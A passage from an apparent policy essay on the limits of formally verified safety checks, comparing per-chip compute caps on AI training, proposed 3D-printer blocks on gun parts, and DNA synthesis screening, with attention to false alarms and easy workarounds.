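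These limits would apply to whatever a chip runs, so unlike a gatekeeper that checks an AI system's outputs, they would also cover openly available models. They would not affect chips already sold or models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

The limits also don't distinguish between purposes. A limit on each chip does not restrict a large project, since a developer with 1,000 chips has 1,000 allowances. A cap on training has to cover the whole data centre, as in one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, where an AI managing a data centre must comply with legal limits on computing and keep out unauthorised programs.

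### 3D printers and gun parts

In 2026 legislators in New York, Washington State and California proposed requiring 3D printers to block gun parts. Under New York's proposal, a printer could start a job only after a detection program had examined the design file and judged that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. If D is the detection program, the printer could carry this theorem:

For every file f, if the printer prints f, then D has accepted f.

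This is easy to prove, but the proof does not show that D can recognise a gun part. Baum and colleagues compare DNA screening to ink printers that refuse to copy banknotes. The banknote check is dependable because there are few kinds of banknote and central banks want machines to recognise them, whereas gun designers have no reason to make their parts recognisable. Many gun parts are also simple tubes, springs and brackets, and whether one is part of a gun or a lamp may depend on what the owner assembles later.

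Rare targets cause the same difficulty here as in DNA screening. Suppose people print a million objects a day, ten of which are gun parts, and D wrongly rejects one harmless object in a thousand. The printers would block about 1,000 harmless objects a day to stop at most ten gun parts. Limiting the list to exact copies of well-known gun designs would cause fewer false alarms but miss new designs.

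Existing home printers would be exempt unless their owners replaced them or updated their software. Hobbyists also build printers from ordinary motors and run them on open-source software they can change. A DNA synthesiser is much harder to build, and IFP reports that a small number of companies and countries supply most of the complex genes. A check on DNA synthesis would therefore cover far more of the people it is meant to stop.
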